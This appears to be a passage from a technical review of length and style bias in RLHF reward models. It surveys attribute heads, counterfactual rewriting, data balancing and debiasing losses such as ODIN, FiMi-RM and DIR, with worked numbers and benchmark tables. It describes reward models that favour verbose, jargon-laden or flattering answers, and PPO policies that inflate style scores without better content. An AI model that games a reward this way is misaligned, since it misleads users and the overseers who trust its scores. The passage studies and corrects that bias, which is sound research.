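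A reward model can also favour length so consistently that the effect of length never varies. Suppose it adds 0.5 points for every 100 tokens, and the wrong answer is 100 tokens longer in each of four pairs. Length then contributes −0.5 to every margin, with a variance of zero. If content favours the right answers by 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, content alone would rank all four pairs correctly, but with the length bias the model ranks only the last one correctly.

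Finally, the effect of length can move from one head to another. Let $q$ be the difference in quality between two answers and $\ell$ the difference in their lengths, in hundreds of tokens. The reward is the mean of a helpfulness score and a verbosity score.

| | Helpfulness difference | Verbosity difference | Reward margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $q + 0.1\,\ell$ | $0.8\,\ell$ | $0.5\,q + 0.45\,\ell$ |
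| After | $q + 0.8\,\ell$ | $0.1\,\ell$ | $0.5\,q + 0.45\,\ell$ |

The variance of the verbosity difference falls by 98 per cent, but the reward margin in every pair stays the same. The bias is also harder to remove, because dropping the verbosity score now leaves most of the length effect in place.

SMORM's helpfulness head went from scoring elaborate versions 0.28 lower than concise ones to scoring them 0.22 higher. This change may be legitimate, because RM-Bench's concise versions are summaries and some leave out useful content.

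### What makes up the variance of the reward

The variance of a single attribute affects decisions only through the reward margin, which also depends on the weights and on how the attributes vary together:

$$\operatorname{Var}(m) = \sum_k w_k^2 \operatorname{Var}(d_k) + 2\sum_{j<k} w_j w_k \operatorname{Cov}(d_j, d_k).$$

With equal weights, complexity and verbosity account for 37 per cent of the first sum on Normal pairs for the baseline and 10 per cent for SMORM. By this measure, style did not dominate the baseline's decisions even before joint training. But the covariances could change either figure considerably, and Zhang and colleagues report none of them. The five attributes have ten covariances, six of them between a content score and a style score. A correlation of 0.5 between helpfulness and complexity differences for the baseline would alone add about a fifth to its total.

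The decomposition also gives a rough idea of how much the style noise mattered. If all five differences are uncorrelated and follow bell curves, the plain mean picks the right answer in 56 per cent of Normal pairs for the baseline and 80 per cent for SMORM. Replacing only the baseline's complexity and verbosity differences with SMORM's gives 53 per cent, while replacing only its helpfulness, correctness and coherence differences gives 76 per cent. The assumptions are clearly too simple, since SMORM's real accuracy was about 69 per cent, but the gap between 53 and 76 per cent is large. The baseline's scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones, so removing noise from its style scores would not have helped it much.

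A better summary than the variance of one attribute is the share of the reward margin's variance that comes from style. Write $u$ for the content part of the margin and $b$ for the style part. Then

$$\text{style share} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(b, m)}{\operatorname{Var}(m)} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(b) + \operatorname{Cov}(u,b)}{\operatorname{Var}(m)},$$

and the content share, defined in the same way, makes up the rest. Suppose $u$ has a variance of 1 and $b$ a variance of 0.25. If their covariance is 0.3, the style share is 30 per cent. If it is −0.3, the share is −8 per cent, because the style part now partly offsets the content part. The variance of the style part is the same in both cases.

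Halving every score leaves this share unchanged, as it should. The share still doesn't reflect a constant bonus for length, because adding the same amount to every pair doesn't change the variance. Averaging $b\,m$ and $m^2$ without first subtracting their means solves this. In the example with four pairs, it gives a style share of 33 per cent instead of zero.

### Better evidence of style bias

Calculations based on the attribute heads cannot detect length bias that has moved into the helpfulness score. To detect it, an analyst has to measure style from the text itself, as *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* does with simple counts.

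Fein and colleagues also estimate a share of variance without using attribute heads. They use how much more likely an answer is under one language model than under others as a sign of that model's style, and correlate this with the reward. The squared rank correlation suggests that model style accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in reward ranks on average, and for 4 to 16 per cent with individual models. They treat these figures as a heuristic. Squaring also removes the sign of the correlation, so the figures don't show whether the reward model favours or penalises a style, and some of the association may reflect quality.

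Regression can separate the two with independent quality ratings. In the fit $m = \beta\,\ell + \gamma\,q$, the ratio $\beta/\gamma$ is how many quality points 100 extra tokens are worth. Halving every score halves both $\beta$ and $\gamma$, so the ratio stays the same. In the example where length moves between heads, the ratio is 0.9 before and after. With the constant bonus, it is 0.5 even though the variance due to length is zero.

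Hard accuracy counts actual decisions and does not depend on quality ratings, so SMORM's rise from 40 to 56 per cent is stronger evidence than any of the variances. However, the rise reflects both better recognition of content and less influence from style. The bell-curve estimate used for the published reward models implies that a richer style shifts the margin by 0.37 standard deviations for the baseline and 0.28 for SMORM. This is a fall of about a quarter, whereas the variances on Normal pairs fall by 85 to 91 per cent.

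Hard accuracy can also rise while Easy accuracy falls. *SteerRM* (2026) describes a method that suppresses a reward model's internal features for Markdown. When the researchers applied features found in one reward model to five others, Hard accuracy rose but Easy accuracy fell. They suggest that the features also carried information some models used to score clarity or structure.

Averages across subjects can hide opposite biases. Liu and colleagues tested a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on the Nectar preference dataset. In chat, it was right on 74.5 per cent of Easy pairs and 15.9 per cent of Hard ones, which indicates a strong preference for elaborate answers. The figures for mathematics were 32.1 and 63.6 per cent, so there it strongly preferred plain answers. Zhang and colleagues' tables pool all subjects, so a small average effect of style could hide large effects in chat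 or code.

### Variance across pairs and across training sets

SMORM's second theorem predicts that joint training reduces variance, meaning how much the score of one answer would change if the model were trained on a different sample of data. The tables instead show how much the score difference varies across thousands of pairs when the model stays fixed, so the theorem doesn't support the variance argument.

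For example, five models trained on different samples might give one answer verbosity scores of 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. The theorem concerns the variance of those five scores, which is 0.02. To produce a row of the tables, an analyst would take just one of the five models and compare its scores for the two answers in each pair.

The two variances can differ greatly. A perfect verbosity head would give each answer the same score after every training run, yet the differences between its scores would vary widely across pairs of short and long answers. The two variances are more closely linked on style-matched pairs, where random errors from training add to the spread. The lower variance on Normal pairs is therefore consistent with the theorem. Testing the theorem would require training each kind of model several times on different samples and comparing its scores for the same answers.

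Neither variance measures a systematic preference for long answers, which models trained on different samples would share.

### What happened to the attributes during PPO

Zhang and colleagues also found that in PPO, an ordinary reward raised only the policy's complexity and verbosity scores, while SMORM's preference head raised all five scores. They conclude that a conventional single-score model usually can't capture everything that makes one answer better than another.

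The ordinary policy's scores look like style bias, and the gold model did not rate its answers highly. That low rating is more convincing because the gold model seems to favour elaborate answers. Ray2333's *reward model Mistral 7B instruct Unified Feedback* describes a public model that fits Zhang and colleagues' description of the gold model. Its training data include WebGPT and Anthropic's preference pairs, in both of which annotators slightly favoured longer answers. In Liu and colleagues' tests, this model was right on 87.1 per cent of Easy pairs, 35.3 per cent of Hard pairs and only 12.9 per cent of Hard chat pairs. If the ordinary policy's answers became longer and this model still did not score them highly, their content probably did get worse.

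The gold model's bias toward elaborate answers also makes the SMORM policy's rising gold score weaker evidence of better content. That policy's attribute scores are weaker evidence too, because they come from the same backbone as its reward, whereas the ordinary policy's reward came from a separate model.

A rising verbosity score may not have meant longer answers, because the SMORM in the RM-Bench tables gave higher verbosity scores to plainer answers. The SMORM used during PPO was trained on different pairs and may not do the same, but if it does, the SMORM policy's answers became plainer during training. Average token counts during training would show whether the answers got longer or shorter. An attribute model trained separately from both rewards could then help show whether the content improved.

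## Changing the training data so that style does not predict the label

Developers can also try to prevent a reward model from learning a preference for style. If the longer of two equally good answers is preferred a fraction $p$ of the time, the Bradley-Terry loss is smallest when the reward model gives the longer one a bonus of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. This bonus is 0.41 when the longer answer is preferred 60 per cent of the time, and zero when it is preferred half the time, so in the second case any preference for long or short answers raises the loss. The same holds for headings, jargon or any other style feature. The hard part is finding or making pairs of equally good answers.

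### Balancing the counts

The simplest approach is length-balanced sampling, which selects training pairs so that the longer answer wins about half of them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, use it to train a small reward model for each attribute. (This is a different group from SMORM's.) For each attribute, they split the pairs into those where the chosen answer is at least as long as the rejected one, a share $f^+$, and the rest, a share $f^-$. The first group then supplies this share of the training sample:

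$$\hat f^{+} = \frac{e^{f^+/\tau}}{e^{f^+/\tau} + e^{f^-/\tau}} .$$

With a 60–40 split, $\tau = 1$ reduces the larger share to 55 per cent, and larger values bring it closer to half. Values below about 0.5 make the imbalance worse. Zhang and colleagues' method did worse when they removed both the balancing and a length penalty in the loss. It also did worse when they removed only the penalty, so balancing alone did not give the full benefit. Balancing can also reduce accuracy.

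Balancing a dataset so that longer and shorter answers win equally often doesn't guarantee that the longer answer wins half of the pairs whose answers are equally good. The table shows two invented datasets of 1,000 pairs each. In both, annotators always pick the better answer when there is one, and the longer answer wins 600 pairs. Balancing keeps 400 of those and all 400 pairs that the shorter answer wins.

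| | Longer is better | Shorter is better | Equal, longer wins | Equal, shorter wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators favour length, before | 300 | 300 | 300 | 100 |
| Annotators favour length, after | 200 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Annotators are neutral, before | 360 | 160 | 240 | 240 |
| Annotators are neutral, after | 240 | 160 | 160 | 240 |

In the first dataset, the longer answer still wins two thirds of the equal pairs after balancing, so the best bonus falls only from 1.10 to 0.69. In the second, annotators had no length bias, and long answers were better more often. Balancing therefore creates a bias against long answers, with a best bonus of −0.41. The two datasets have identical win counts, so a developer can't tell from the counts which case applies.

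### Rewriting one answer: Flattery, Fluff, and Fog

Counterfactual pairs are meant to hold quality constant. A language model rewrites an answer to change one feature, for example by padding the text, and leaves everything else alone.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, using 100 questions per feature. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to each question to have more of the feature, then rewrote the result to have less of it. They compared the two rewrites, a procedure called RATE, so that the side effects of rewriting would not appear in only one answer. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Judging vagueness required technical knowledge, so the researchers did it themselves.

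Four reward models trained on the same Skywork collection of preference pairs scored the longer answer higher 60.1 per cent of the time, while people preferred it 33.7 per cent of the time. The models scored the answer with more jargon higher 47.5 per cent of the time, while people preferred it 20.9 per cent of the time. Across the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on an average of 39.4 per cent of pairs.

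Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the difference in each feature with the choices. The average correlation was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. They describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's choices, but the opposite signs matter more, because people leaned slightly against the features that the model favoured. Structure was an exception. The models chose the more structured answer 89.5 per cent of the time, but people liked structure about as much, so this preference is not clearly a bias.

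Some of the models' preferences may come from the training labels. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators chose the list 65.5 per cent of the time when only one answer was a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time when only one contained jargon. Length and vagueness, though, correlated about as weakly with the training labels as with people's votes on the rewritten pairs, so imbalanced labels are a poor explanation for the models' preference for long and vague answers.

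To correct the models, the team took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They call these flipped pairs, although the labels stay the same. They fine-tuned each reward model on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. For structure and jargon, they also added some ordinary pairs. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95 per cent intervals.

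| Feature | Preference for the answer with more of it | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and the average gap between the models' and people's preference rates fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. RewardBench scores barely changed. A single model trained on 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness improved on all three, but its RewardBench score fell by about 0.9 per cent.

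The clear gains are for vagueness and jargon. For length, the models chose the longer answer much less often, but their agreement with people barely rose. If no choices switched to the longer answer, about 9 points of the 15.2-point fall came from switches that brought the models into agreement with people, and about 6 came from switches that ended agreement.

This is to be expected, because the answer with the feature always loses in these pairs, which teaches the model to penalise the feature rather than ignore it. A penalty offsets an existing preference only if it happens to be the right size. The models already matched people on structure and favoured sycophancy less than people did, so a penalty could only move them further from people's preferences. The rejected answer was also worse to begin with, so a model can often rank the new pair correctly without learning anything about style.

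### Varying length and content separately: the Causal Lens study

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) combine two kinds of pair in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*. In the first, a rewrite keeps the content but changes the length by adding or removing filler, repetition and formatting. In the second, a rewrite keeps the length but changes the content by removing details or substituting other facts. They divide lengths into five bands, such as 98 to 204 tokens, and treat two answers in the same band as equally long.

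The team sampled 50,000 pairs in which annotators had preferred the longer answer, and used GPT-4o-mini to produce about 945,000 rewritten comparisons. They then discarded the annotators' labels and had a reward model score the pairs. For example, if the model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B, but prefers B once A has been shortened to B's length, its preference has flipped. The team called a pair length-biased if the preference flipped in more than half of its rewritten comparisons, and 47 per cent of pairs qualified.

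For these pairs, the new training data label B better than the shortened A, and the original A better than a version of the same length with altered content. The first label comes from the reward model itself. If annotators had preferred A for details that the shortening removed, the model's switch to B would reflect lost content rather than length bias. The second label can also be wrong. In one published example, about a musician's albums, the altered version adds the names of two hit songs, which arguably makes it the more informative answer, but the method labels it worse.

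The main test used Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred a clearly shorter answer. Fine-tuning on the new data raised a 3-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on these pairs from 24.9 to 49.3 per cent. Its RewardBench average rose from 48.6 to 50.6, with chat falling from 71.8 to 49.1 and safety rising from 33.4 to 52.9. Random guessing would score about 50 per cent on all of these, so the training removed the preference for length but left a model that could barely recognise better answers in these tests.

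The policies trained with the new reward models did much better than this suggests. Their length-controlled win rate against Llama-2-7B-chat was 36 to 37 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for the policy trained with the original reward model, and their answers were almost half as long. Shorter answers alone may not explain the gain, because a policy trained with ODIN wrote equally short answers and had a win rate of only 12 per cent. However, Kim and colleagues trained the ODIN policy with different software and settings, so its results are not strictly comparable.

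### Borrowing answers from other prompts: RRM and Crome

Changing the prompt also varies style without changing an answer's text. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, combine each prompt with its own two answers and four answers written for two other prompts. An answer written for the prompt always beats one written for another prompt, and two answers written for other prompts tie. This gives 14 new pairs per prompt, eight with a winner and six ties.

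The eight pairs with a winner are exactly balanced because, across the whole dataset, each answer wins four times with its own prompt and loses four times with other prompts. Long answers and answers full of emojis therefore win as often as they lose, and nobody has to list these features. In the original data, the longer answer won about 60 per cent of pairs. After the team added the new pairs, keeping only those that an ordinary reward model predicted poorly, the lengths of chosen and rejected answers were much closer to balanced.

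RRM raised the RewardBench average of a 9-billion-parameter model from 80.6 to 84.2, and its Chat-Hard score from 51.5 to 65.6, but its Reasoning score fell from 94.6 to 90.6. In best-of-64 sampling, the selected answers averaged 1,770 characters, down from 2,992.

A reward model could fit all the new pairs by scoring on-topic answers above off-topic ones, and still favour the longer of two on-topic answers. The original pairs, which still reward length, would encourage this. The shorter best-of-64 answers suggest that it didn't happen to any great extent. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that some qualities matter whatever the prompt. Safety is one, but their rules can label a safe and an unsafe answer a tie, or make an unsafe answer the winner because it is on topic.

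*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) adds rewriting to this idea, but the rewrites change an answer's quality instead of its style. Its method, Crome, uses a language model to list the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and then to improve or worsen an answer on one of them. Crome labels the better version as preferred. If that version is also longer, the pair would teach the reward model to prefer length, so Crome also pairs the same two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie.

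The table compares the methods on Gemma-2-9B models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. reWordBench is a version of RewardBench with changes that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrasing or odd spacing. Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it because its creators had not released the data.

| Training | RewardBench | Chat-Hard | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 79.1 | 58.9 | 61.5 |
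| RRM | 83.5 | 69.2 | 65.7 |
| Crome | 85.5 | 65.8 | 69.8 |

Crome scored higher than RRM overall, mostly because of its safety scores, while RRM kept its lead on Chat-Hard. Neither benchmark isolates the effect of length. Crome's results also depend on which model rewrites the answers. With reward models that compare two answers directly, its lead over RRM on reWordBench was 8.0 points when Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the new answers and 3.2 points when the open model Gemma-3-27B did.

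### When a rewrite changes the content

A rewriting model told to change only the style may also change the content. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example of padding, the longer version of a sentence about the benefits of exercise specifies aerobic exercise for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, a stress hormone. A reader could reasonably prefer the longer version for that information. Vagueness is barely a style feature, since making an answer vaguer means removing specific claims.

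RATE's second rewrite helps with side effects that any rewriting would cause, such as a more polished tone. It doesn't help if lengthening an answer reliably adds facts and shortening it removes them. The human votes are a better safeguard because they don't require the content to be identical. If a rewrite improves an answer, people can vote for it, and the reward model should score it higher. But the team collected votes only for its test pairs, not for its training pairs.

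Kim and colleagues filtered their rewrites with a classifier that predicts whether two answers have the same content. They trained it on the rewrites, labelling each pair "same" or "different" according to the instruction given to GPT-4o-mini. Such a classifier can learn to detect which instruction GPT-4o-mini was given rather than whether it followed that instruction, and it rejected at most about 1 per cent of pairs.

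Crome verifies its rewrites, then keeps the pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about. This concentrates training on informative pairs, but it can also keep pairs that are mislabeled because the rewrite failed, since the model appears to get those wrong too. For pairs labeled as ties, Srivastava and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the question instead of the answer. They also tried using paraphrases as ties, but warn that paraphrasing may alter the content.

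In mathematics and code, an answer key or unit tests can confirm that a padded solution is still correct. For open-ended questions, people would have to check at least a sample of the training pairs.

### Rewritten answers and attribute ratings

These methods rank two answers, which is enough to train a preference head, but an attribute head trained by regression needs a numeric rating for each answer. Suppose annotators rated an answer 4 for helpfulness, 4 for correctness and 2 for verbosity, and a language model then pads it. Correctness should stay at 4 and verbosity should rise, but nobody knows whether verbosity should be 3 or 4, or whether helpfulness falls. Copying the old ratings would teach the verbosity head to ignore padding.

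The answers RRM borrows from other prompts have the same problem. They are off-topic, so they presumably deserve 0 for helpfulness, but HelpSteer2 rates verbosity relative to the request, and it is unclear what verbosity score an off-topic answer should get.

With SMORM's design, a developer can train the preference head on the new pairs without collecting attribute ratings for them. However, those pairs would not directly correct a reward that averages the attribute heads' scores.

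The instruction given to the rewriting model supplies part of the missing information. A padded copy should score higher than the original on verbosity and the same on correctness, while a copy with a planted error should score lower on correctness. A developer could train each attribute head on these comparisons and use the ratings of the original answers to set the scale. None of these studies tried this with rewritten answers.

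Human annotators could rate the rewrites directly on a small scale. HelpSteer2 uses at least three annotators per answer, each rating five attributes. At that minimum, the 1,000 padded answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues used for length would need 15,000 ratings, and the 412,286 training pairs in the Causal Lens study would need about six million. A language model could supply the ratings cheaply, but if it rates answers as more helpful because they are long, it would put the length bias back into the data.

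## Training the reward model to separate length from quality

Developers can also keep the preference pairs unchanged and modify the reward model's loss or architecture. Some methods train a separate part of the model to capture the preference for length, which developers later remove. Others penalise any dependence of the reward on length. Both approaches have to separate a preference for length from a preference for better answers that happen to be long, and developers can't distinguish the two from the pairs alone.

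### A separate expert or head for length

Product-of-experts training, which Shen and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains two reward models together on the same pairs. The main expert has 7 billion parameters and the "bias-only" expert has 560 million. If each expert gives a probability that the chosen answer wins, multiplying the two probabilities and rescaling is the same as adding the experts' margins:

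$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(m_{\text{main}} + m_{\text{bias}}\big).$$

Suppose the longer of two equally good answers wins 60 per cent of the time, and the bias-only expert gives it a bonus of 0.41, which predicts that rate. Each pair won by the longer answer then pushes the main expert towards length with a strength of 0.4, and each pair won by the shorter answer pushes it away with a strength of 0.6. Over 100 pairs, the pushes total 60 × 0.4 = 24 towards length and 40 × 0.6 = 24 away from it, so the main expert gets no net push to prefer longer answers. Developers discard the bias-only expert before PPO.

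The loss depends only on the sum of the two margins, so the main expert could just as well learn the length bonus itself. To discourage this, Shen and colleagues gave the bias-only expert a smaller network and a higher learning rate, and added random noise to its input to obscure the meaning. The method assumes that such an expert will learn little besides length.

The bias-only expert seems to have learned more than bias. In ablation tests on Anthropic's pairs, it agreed with annotators about 66.7 per cent of the time, almost as often as the main expert. In a public subset of those pairs, the longer answer wins only 58 per cent of the time, so length alone can't explain this accuracy. Discarding the bias-only expert may therefore discard some knowledge of quality. The correlation between length and reward fell only modestly, from 0.39 to 0.30 for one model and from 0.28 to 0.22 for another.

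ODIN, from 2024, uses one backbone with two linear heads, one for quality ($r_Q$) and one for length ($r_L$). Its loss measures length directly. With $\ell$ for an answer's token count, $\Delta$ for a pairwise difference and $\rho$ for the Pearson correlation over a training batch, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta r_Q + \Delta r_L) + \lambda_1\big(|\rho(r_Q,\ell)| - \rho(r_L,\ell)\big) + \lambda_2\,|w_Q^\top w_L| .$$

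The first term fits the labels with both heads together. The second trains the length head's output to correlate with token count and the quality head's output not to, and the third keeps the heads' weight vectors at right angles. Developers then drop the length head and train the policy on $r_Q$ alone. The method assumes that a quality score should have no linear relation to length.

ODIN's length head is trained to track token count regardless of the prompt, whereas a verbosity head trained on HelpSteer2 learns from annotators' ratings of length relative to the request. ODIN's length head also helps predict the preference, so it can capture the part of the reward that depends on length, while the correlation penalty penalizes the other head for tracking length. Training a verbosity head doesn't stop the helpfulness head from using length, so the developer has to correct for it afterwards,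 as ArmoRM does with a penalty.

### What a zero correlation can miss

ODIN's penalty uses the correlation between length and reward across answers to different prompts, so a reward model can reduce the penalty by shifting all the rewards for a prompt up or down, without changing which answer it prefers for any prompt. Suppose one prompt has answers of 50 and 100 tokens with rewards of 0 and 1, and another has answers of 300 and 350 tokens with rewards of −0.2 and 0.8. The correlation over all four answers is zero, but the longer answer to each prompt still scores one point higher.

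Pearson correlation also measures only linear relationships. If answers of 50, 100 and 150 tokens get rewards of 0, 1 and 0, the correlation is zero even though length determines the reward.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, address the second problem. Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages:

1. **Warm-up.** An ordinary reward model learns from the pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss and acquires its usual length bias.
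2. **Fitting.** A tiny network with about 6,400 parameters sees only an answer's token count and returns a number $\hat r(\ell)$. Training maximises the correlation between this number and the reward, while the reward model stays fixed.
3. **Debiasing.** The reward model trains on the Bradley-Terry loss plus $|\rho(r, \hat r)|$, which penalises any correlation with the fitted curve. Every eight steps, training switches between the reward model and the small network, so the curve keeps up with whatever bias remains.

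The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in places fell slightly. The method assumes that everything length can predict about the reward is bias, even if longer answers are better on average. The third stage still computes its correlation across prompts, so the reward model could in principle satisfy it by shifting the rewards for whole prompts.

The accuracy figures suggest that the preferences themselves changed. Zhao and colleagues trained reward models on 30,000 of Anthropic's pairs and split the test pairs by which answer annotators had chosen. The fixed penalty in the table subtracts a constant amount per token.

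| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B: all | Longer chosen | Shorter chosen | Gemma2-9B: all | Longer chosen | Shorter chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1 | 80.7 | 56.9 | 66.4 | 80.9 | 47.6 |
| Fixed length penalty | 70.5 | 79.8 | 59.0 | 67.3 | 79.4 | 51.8 |
| ODIN | 70.1 | 78.6 | 59.5 | 67.8 | 76.8 | 56.7 |
| FiMi-RM | 69.8 | 73.6 | 65.7 | 67.3 | 69.1 | 66.4 |

With FiMi-RM, the gap between the two kinds of pair fell from 24 points to 8 for Qwen and from 33 to 3 for Gemma. Overall accuracy barely changed, even though the small network used some of the training steps, leaving the reward model with about 63 per cent as many updates as the ordinary one. The bell-curve estimate applied earlier to RM-Bench gives a similar result. For Qwen, the effect of length on the margin falls from 0.35 standard deviations to 0.11, while the effect of content stays at 0.52.

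Zhao and colleagues also used each reward model to pick the best of eight answers and to relabel pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO). The table shows AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rates against the starting model.

| Reward model | Best of 8, Qwen | Best of 8, Gemma | DPO, Qwen | DPO, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.3 | 62.9 | 58.6 | 57.4 |
| Fixed length penalty | 69.2 | 62.7 | 57.7 | 57.8 |
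| ODIN | 71.4 | 63.5 | 58.9 | 58.0 |
| FiMi-RM | 72.6 | 66.7 | 62.2 | 59.5 |

FiMi-RM had the highest win rate in every column, but its fitted curve may not be the reason. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the curve with a straight line, the best-of-eight win rate for Qwen was 71.7, only 0.9 points lower. A polynomial curve did much worse, at 67.1. Correlation with a straight-line function of length is the same as correlation with length itself, up to sign, so the straight-line version needs no fitted model. Most of the gain over the ordinary model therefore seems to come from penalising correlation in a second phase of training.

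### Limiting the information about a bias

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, replace correlation with mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another and is zero only when the two are independent. Their method, DIR, which Li and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, aims to maximise

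$$I(\text{preference};\, x, y, \bar y) \;-\; \lambda\, I(\text{preference};\, b),$$

where $y$ and $\bar y$ are the two answers and $b$ is a label for the bias. For length, $b$ records only whether the chosen answer is the longer one. Maximising a lower bound on the first term turns out to be ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

For the second term, DIR trains a small classifier $q$ to guess $b$ from $\Delta h$, the difference between the backbone's vectors for the two answers. The reward model then changes its vectors to make the guesses uninformative, by minimising

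$$\frac1B\sum_{i}\Big[\log q(b_i \mid \Delta h_i) - \frac1B\sum_{j}\log q(b_j \mid \Delta h_i)\Big]$$

over a batch of $B$ pairs. (The published loss has the opposite sign, which contradicts the accompanying explanation and is presumably a slip.) Suppose the chosen answer is longer in half the batch. If the classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.9, that pair adds 1.10 to the sum. If it can only guess at 0.5, the pair adds nothing.

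The reward margin is computed from $\Delta h$, so if $\Delta h$ carries no information about which answer is longer, neither does the margin. Comparing answers within a pair also avoids the problem of rewards shifting between prompts. But if $\Delta h$ encodes length in a form that the classifier $q$ can't detect, the penalty is small and the bias remains. The yes-or-no label $b$ also doesn't record how much longer an answer is. And if longer answers really are better more often, an accurate preference must carry some information about $b$, so a large $\lambda$ would remove some information about quality.

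DIR reduced length bias only partly. On RM-Bench, the correlation between reward and length was 0.533 for an ordinary model trained on Skywork's pairs, compared with 0.468 for DIR. The ordinary model had learned to favour length even though the chosen texts in its training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones, at 623 tokens against 707.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues altered 40 per cent of the HelpSteer3 pairs by adding the flattering phrase "Yes, you are right." They added it to the chosen answer in 70 per cent of these pairs and to the rejected answer in the rest. One version of DIR targeted only length, and another targeted both length and the phrase.

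| Training | RM-Bench Easy | Normal | Hard | Correlation of length and reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0 | 72.8 | 39.9 | 0.48 |
| DIR, length | 88.7 | 72.4 | 44.3 | 0.42 |
| DIR, length and sycophancy | 88.0 | 75.1 | 46.9 | 0.44 |

Hard accuracy improved but stayed below chance, so both versions still strongly favoured elaborate answers. The version with the lowest correlation didn't have the highest Hard accuracy, which is another reason not to rely on correlation alone.

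DIR worked better on biases with a clear label. Li and colleagues added the flattering phrase to rejected answers in the test set. The ordinary model then picked the right answer 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 88.6 per cent for a version of DIR that targeted only sycophancy. Adding the length penalty reduced DIR's accuracy to 84.4 per cent, so the two corrections interfered with each other.

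To test formatting bias, the team added training pairs in which the same answer was marked as better when it was in bold (0.7 per cent of the data) or in a list (1.4 per cent). These pairs made an ordinary model prefer bold text 89 per cent of the time and lists 92.5 per cent. DIR reduced both figures to about 51 or 52 per cent, close to the ideal of 50. Deleting the added pairs reduced the bias equally well, but the resulting model scored lower than DIR on all four RewardBench categories.

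### Guarantees from representation learning

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, try to find the unbiased part of a text before training any reward model. They assume that hidden variables generate each prompt and answer. Some variables, $Z_S$, depend on a known spurious attribute $S$, such as length or flattery, while the rest, $Z_C$, are independent of it. A reward model that takes only $Z_C$ as input can't respond to $S$.

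Their first theorem states that the data determine $Z_C$ up to a reversible relabelling. It assumes that all the hidden variables can be recovered exactly from the text, and that the learned model reproduces the joint distribution of text and $S$. It also assumes that $S$ affects the spurious variables strongly enough that the probability of any event involving them differs between at least two values of $S$.

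For length, the most important restriction is that $Z_C$ includes only what is independent of length. If complete answers tend to be longer, completeness belongs to $Z_S$ and is excluded from the reward model's input. The theorem guarantees that the method removes whatever is statistically related to length, but it doesn't guarantee that the method keeps everything relevant to quality.

A second theorem covers the case where nobody has named the spurious attribute. It assumes several annotators, each of whom scores answers by a weighted sum of some of the hidden variables, and the weights must vary enough between annotators. The data then determine which variables all the annotators use. These are exactly the unbiased variables only if every annotator uses every unbiased variable and no spurious variable influences all the annotators. If all of them lean even slightly towards long answers,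 the method treats length as a genuine preference.

The practical version, CARD, trains a network that compresses a text into two sets of variables and reconstructs the text from them. Its loss is

$$\text{reconstruction error} + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(Z \mid \text{text}) \,\|\, p(Z \mid S)\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z_C, S),$$

where the last term is a general measure of dependence between $Z_C$ and $S$. A small reward model then learns preferences from $Z_C$ alone. Real training data are limited and the optimisation may not find the best fit, so the guarantee doesn't carry over in full. Even on synthetic data that met the assumptions, the recovered and true variables predicted each other with an average $R^2$ of 0.83, where 1 is perfect.

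The main text experiments concern flattery and irrelevant topics, not length. In one, positive shoe reviews in the training data mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size, but the test data changed this link. An ordinary model's accuracy fell to 31 per cent in the worst case, while CARD's fell to 60 per cent. Guessing between two options gives about 50 per cent, so CARD avoided the false cue but didn't learn the task very well.

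### Letting the prompt decide how much length counts

Removing every link between length and reward assumes that length never matters. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that the importance of length depends on the request. A question that begins "Explain to me like I'm five" usually calls for more detail than one about what makes garlic spicy. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that users sometimes ask for long answers and that the right correlation between length and reward may not be zero.

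Bu and colleagues' method, ALBM, keeps ODIN's two heads and adds a third that reads only the prompt and sets a weight $g(x)$ for length:

$$r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + g(x)\, r_L(x,y).$$

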